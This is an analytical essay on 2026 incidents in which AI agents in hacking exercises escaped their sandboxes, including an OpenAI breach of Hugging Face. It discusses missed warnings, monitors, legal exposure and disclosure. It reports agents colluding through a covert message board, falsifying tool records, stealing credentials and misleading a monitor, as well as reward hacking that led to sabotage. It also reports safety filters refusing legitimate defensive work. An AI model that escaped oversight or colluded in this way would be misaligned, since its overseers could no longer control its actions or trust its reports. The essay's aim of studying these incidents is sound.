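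Many alignment researchers saw the incidents as an early warning of something worse. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at the company, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. The break-ins don't support any particular number. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts reached a narrower conclusion in July, that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

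The alignment side's best argument comes from how the agents behaved. METR looked at 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack took off, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help the group's research on cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Some refused, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". Clearer rules may not be enough to stop an agent that knows it shouldn't do something and does it anyway.

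Misbehaviour can also weaken the controls that security engineers rely on. In at least 7% of the transcripts METR studied, agents had falsified tool records, mostly as small tests. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. As far as anyone can tell, Mythos 5 was not trying to deceive the monitor, but its reasoning passed its own bias on to it.

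### A middle position

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) try to combine the two views. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions and that the incidents are primarily a security matter, but they don't think 30-year-old methods will be enough. They describe AI control as security for AI agents, and argue that companies need to invest in it and should be liable for what their agents do. They also agree with the safety community that technical and policy measures are urgent.

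They disagree with alignment researchers mainly about where additional funding should go. They expect it to prevent more harm if it is spent on control rather than alignment, because companies have neglected existing control techniques. They also object to treating every rogue agent as a step towards catastrophe, and would rather defend against specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

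OpenAI's tests after the incident support them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI had used neither protection in the exercises. However, it had improved the monitor using knowledge of what the agents did, so the monitoring test was easier than catching a new kind of attack.

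Anthropic's results were more mixed. A filter from its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that attack looked so much like a normal exercise. After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor to detect agents leaving their sandboxes, and it reliably caught all of them. Known methods can evidently help a good deal, but choosing the right one is easier after an incident than before it.

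Kapoor and Narayanan's position is less neutral than it first appears, because calling AI control a branch of security moves some of the alignment community's work across the boundary. Control developed largely within that community, and Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on METR's team, co-wrote one of its founding papers in 2023. Funding would go to much the same work under either name, but a critic could as easily say that these incidents show the value of alignment research, since it produced many of the methods that Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to adopt.

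Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a developer is still testing a model.

### Would either defence have been enough?

If better behaviour by the models would have prevented the incidents, they were not purely security failures, and if isolation would have helped, they were not purely alignment failures. The table shows the results of both tests. Anthropic says that isolation would have prevented its four incidents, and the other answers are inferences from the published accounts.

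| Case | Isolation alone | A well-behaved model alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, if it had held; OpenAI thought it would | Yes, if almost every agent had behaved well |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Yes | Yes: the model had strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with a similar name | Yes | Yes: it would have checked that it had permission |
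| Internal research model | Yes | Yes: it would have stopped when its target disappeared |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes, though a working command to stop might also have been enough |
| AISI and the open-source project | Yes, but AISI wanted to test with internet access | Yes |

Either adequate security or adequate alignment would probably have prevented every case, so both had to fail before anyone came to harm. People who call the break-ins "really" a failure of security, or of alignment, are choosing which of two necessary causes to mention. The choice affects budgets and reputations, which may be why they argue about it.

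It is more useful to compare how far a developer can rely on each defence. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Isolation is also impossible when an agent needs the internet for a test, as in AISI's case, or for its job, as most agents that customers use do.

Good behaviour has to be extremely consistent to replace isolation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and only one in 1,000 was willing to break out, there would still be about 20 willing agents, and hundreds of others could use what one of them discovered through the message board. A single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. No current test could show that a model is reliable enough to run without isolation.

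Another explanation is that in most of these cases the agent had a task it could not finish and no good way to stop. Neither side emphasised this much in public, although a safety engineer would probably have started with it. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Opus 4.6 tried to quit but couldn't. When Anthropic reran the internal research model's incident with clear permission to abandon a broken exercise, the model gave up every time within four steps of finding its target gone.

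An impossible task that gives the agent no way to stop is what engineers call a hazard, and someone could have found it before any agent misbehaved. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that an exercise has a solution before they run it, and OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken. Impossible tasks do not explain every case, however. AISI found that in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

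The companies have mostly avoided choosing between security and alignment in their plans. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI is strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring, and training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers. Anthropic is also working on both containment and training.

### Does the law reach these tests?

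American hacking law depends on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that the offence requires knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's experiments on what Claude knew would not settle this, because a court would ask what the company's staff knew. Hutchins thought that OpenAI had treated the disclosure more as publicity than as an apology. Fifteen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

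In Europe the argument is about whether the rules apply to testing. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

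Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market, as well as models that exist solely for scientific research. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal model, which the company never meant to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

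The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent inside Hugging Face's servers was operating in the real world. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to trials a company deliberately holds outside the laboratory, and that it had tried to confine its agents. On that reading, a developer whose sandbox fails would be in a better legal position than one that openly tests on the internet.

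The Commission may also be limited in what it can do about the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents lost their access on 13 July and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only began on 2 August. The exemption will matter more in future cases, because developers measure a model's hacking ability before release, often with its usual safeguards switched off.

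## What gets lost between the groups, and what has been tried to prevent it?

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the exercises continued. Also in 2026, safety filters blocked people defending their own systems, outside investigators saw only part of the evidence, and no group of specialists was looking for some ordinary faults.

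### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents turned an internal service called Artifactory into a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs what they did there and what the company's staff noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Others began leaving notes there, at first to ask for a missing file | OpenAI describes no response |
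| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking exercise and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the exercise need not stop |
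| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked Artifactory out | Responders found that someone had taken it over, shut it down and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | | Staff brought a rebuilt Artifactory online, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw and resumed the exercises |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July |

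The security team's rebuild of the server erased the message board, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Part of the problem was also in the model, because the rebuild could not erase what the agents had learned. The internal research model had been in training while the board and the internet connection were available. About a day after the exercises resumed, its agents found a new way to leave notes.

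The division between the professions explains the July response well. The security staff followed their usual routine for a break-in. An alignment researcher would more likely have asked why agents that should have been working alone were helping one another. OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

It explains the lost June warning less well. The people who responded to a security tool's alert in June found the message board, but eight days later the leaders of the next security response didn't know about it. The knowledge seems to have been lost within one part of the company, much as the night shift on Piper Alpha never learned from the day shift that a valve was missing. OpenAI has not said which team noticed the activity in May, so they may have been alignment researchers, security engineers or neither.

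There is less evidence about workload. 27 June was a Saturday, and the July outage fell on the Independence Day weekend, so OpenAI may have been short of staff. It gives no figures for how many people were on call or how many alerts they had to handle.

Management probably explains the most. The on-call staff in June had an innocent explanation for the agents' hacking, because the agents were in a hacking exercise. OpenAI is now writing rules on when such behaviour should stop an exercise and who can order a stop, which suggests that it had no clear rules on either. It has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame to accept. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post on the same day, it wrote that they "should" have.

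Nearly everything the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI. Press accounts such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew on the same technical report.

### Three attempts to catch the next warning

OpenAI now sends alerts about misbehaving agents to both researchers and security engineers. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the exercise. The new rule would have required them to pause it, because they had traced the alert to real activity.

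But this holds only if someone had classed the alert as severe. Network probing might not have been classed that way in an exercise where agents were meant to hack. The alarm system is also open to attack. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company in July, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

In late July, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would ask what led an agent to misbehave, whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, and whether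 the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

Such an investigation might have found what the July repair left behind in the model, and systematic records might have connected what one team saw in May with the alert in June. But a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it can't begin until somebody recognises that an incident has happened. METR's questions are also mostly about the model, whereas an accident inquiry would examine why the on-call staff let the exercise go on and why nobody told the July leaders about the board.

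Anthropic moved staff between teams as part of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which its security team began in early April. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. By Anthropic's account, about 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The security changes included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and setting computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

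Most of this happened before Anthropic discovered its own incidents in July, so it wasn't a response to them, and it didn't prevent them. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its models got onto the internet. The extra engineers had strengthened the systems that security teams usually protect. Tests on a partner's machines seem to have been at the margins of every team's responsibilities, and adding staff doesn't help much if nobody has identified the problem.

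### Safety filters that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's responders used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by an unknown attacker. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. With AI's help they did in hours what would usually take days, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

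A filter can judge the text of a request much more easily than the sender's intentions. A responder who wants to know what a piece of malicious code does may submit almost the same text as a criminal who wants to improve it. Developers also had reasons to be strict. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that in June the Trump administration had used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that someone had jailbroken one model's protections against hacking.

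The filters exist to prevent hacking, which is a security aim, but they also hindered people recovering from a hack, so this was not simply a case of safety researchers getting in the way of security engineers. The attacking agents did not face this obstacle because OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

One reply is that defenders already had a way around the filters. SC Media mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, two programmes that restrict access to the companies' models most capable of hacking. On this view, the filters worked as intended and Hugging Face needed verified access. Hugging Face mentions neither programme in its disclosure.

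Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, argued in a piece for SANS that a process for granting exceptions is no fallback during an attack, and that companies should choose and test an open-weight model beforehand. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that gives the same advice, and told readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason. But his point about timing is strong, because the agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend, when a responder can't count on a quick answer to an application for an exception.

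Another defender, Krell of Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. Two examples don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that stricter filters hinder defenders in ways that tests of harmful answers won't reveal.

The open-weight remedy has drawbacks. One commenter on the disclosure pointed out that Hugging Face had computing power to spare and wondered what a smaller victim should do. Attackers can also download the same model and use it without anyone's permission.

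People drew different lessons from the episode. In its disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and recommended having another model ready. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and told Fortune that proprietary models were dangerous to use during an attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he had a commercial reason to prefer them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. The disclosure's more modest conclusion is the best supported, because the company's experience shows that a defender needs a backup model but doesn't show that filters do more harm than good.

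The responders also lacked some knowledge that people who test AI models have. According to SANS, they rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies because they couldn't tell whether scattered pieces of code came from a hacking exercise or were tools hidden by an intruder. Someone who builds such exercises might have recognised the code and guessed sooner where the attack came from.

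ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue later asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. The computing power would help defenders only if they could use it to run models that did not refuse the work.

### How much should outsiders see?

Security engineers usually keep a flaw secret until the product's maker has had time to fix it. Safety researchers want outsiders to examine a developer's evidence that its models are safe, because the developer has an incentive to reach that conclusion.

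OpenAI had an established way to disclose only one of the problems it found in early July. It told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory on 6 July, the day after its staff discovered that someone had taken over the service. The agents' cooperation was arguably the more important discovery, but OpenAI had no equivalent of JFrog to notify about it. Secrecy about a software flaw can also end once users have the patch, while secrecy about a model's tendency to cheat has no such endpoint, because nobody can say when the cheating will stop.

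OpenAI gave METR's investigators access but decided what they could examine. METR says the company chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope, so METR could not check the company's account of the missed warnings.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

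METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. By contrast, the federal board that investigated the Uber and Tesla crashes has legal authority to investigate without a carmaker's invitation.

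In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also took part in that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

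Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had followed the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a leak to the press. According to Chan, they also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the policies and the messages. The accounts may be partly compatible, because an employee can follow a team's usual practice and still break a written rule. OpenAI described its policies as clear. In their letter, published the day before, the researchers wrote that if people could now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed.

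The researchers feared that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That is their impression, and OpenAI disputes their account, but even a mistaken fear of dismissal could keep staff from telling an investigator something useful. The researchers asked for well-defined procedures for working with outsiders. These would reduce guesswork, although a company could write them so narrowly that evaluators learn less than before.

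As a stronger remedy, Delangue proposed a legal duty to publish agents' traces, which would show what engineers had asked an agent to do and what it did. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* contrasts this with Europe's existing duty to report serious incidents, which may not cover a model that was never on the market. Published traces would let anyone check a developer's account. In July's case, they would also have contained credentials and working attack methods, so a regulator or investigator would probably have to read them confidentially first.

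### Faults with no attacker and no bad goal

On 8 May, the agent that first tried to get out through Artifactory had a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, so it could not finish. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but says that unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every task works at the scale of its training.

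OpenAI similarly says that security gaps often come from human error, from someone not realising that a change affects security, or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. These gaps can arise without an intruder planning them or a model having a bad goal, so each group of specialists can easily leave them to another.

Anthropic found many faults of this kind in its training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

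The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up.

The remedy only partly worked. Human review adds little protection if reviewers expect the warnings to be wrong, and here they dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. As a result, flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

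Faults like these can produce the behaviour alignment researchers fear. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model behaved far better, as did several models Anthropic had released.

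The experiment shows the combined effect of many bad environments, but not the effect of the few that normal checks miss. Anthropic also doesn't consider cheating in training the only cause of misalignment. Even so, a maintenance problem can apparently become an alignment problem, and the resulting model can then become a security problem for somebody else.

People in groups often leave a problem for one another to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. One remedy is to put a named person in charge, but that person also has to recognise the danger and have the authority to act on it. Having someone responsible was not enough at OpenAI on 27 June, when the on-call staff did make a decision.

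Safety engineers would claim all of these faults as part of their field, along with over-reliance on automation, as in the Tesla crash. Among the specialists OpenAI says it needs for incidents involving agents are its alignment, safety and security teams, and the post-training team, which refines a model after its initial training. OpenAI is also reviewing its operating practices, but it doesn't mention accident investigators or specialists in human error. These faults therefore go unclaimed mainly inside AI companies, where it may be nobody's job to look for them.

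A company could assign a new team to look for problems that get lost between teams, but everyone else might then stop looking. It may work better to make each team check how its work connects with the others', including what happens to a warning when the on-call staff change.

### What kinds of settlement are these?

Most of these joint efforts resemble one of Abbott's settlements, though some are temporary and some mix two kinds.

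| Arrangement | Kind of settlement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's joint response to misbehaving agents | Division of labour, with rules on who decides | Somebody has to recognise a severe case first |
| OpenAI's risk leads under one head of safety | Division by type of danger, with safety in charge | A dangerous agent may not fit one lead's subject |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers | Temporary subordination to security | It missed evaluations |
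| METR's investigations | Advisory | The company sets the terms |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | A shared document | Partners have to follow it every time |

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. This puts hacking and weapons specialists under the same manager, but it groups them by type of catastrophe rather than by whether an attacker or the model causes it.

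Anthropic's rules for outside testers combine the groups' work more closely. A security engineer would recognise the demands for a sealed sandbox and live monitoring, and a safety engineer would approve of checking beforehand that a task has a solution. Alignment researchers would be interested in the advice to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, as it did in Anthropic's incidents, a model that was told only that it had no access has no rule against using it. Testers can follow all of these rules without deciding which profession they belong to, so the document works as a boundary object.

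Staff have also made joint public appeals. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Security and alignment staff can sign such a document for different reasons, but it doesn't cover how either group should respond to an alert.

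OpenAI's arrangement is harder to make work if security staff consider a system repaired but alignment researchers still distrust the model. That disagreement could have arisen on 7 July, but nobody asked the alignment researchers before the exercises resumed. OpenAI says its new protocol will specify who can approve a restart.
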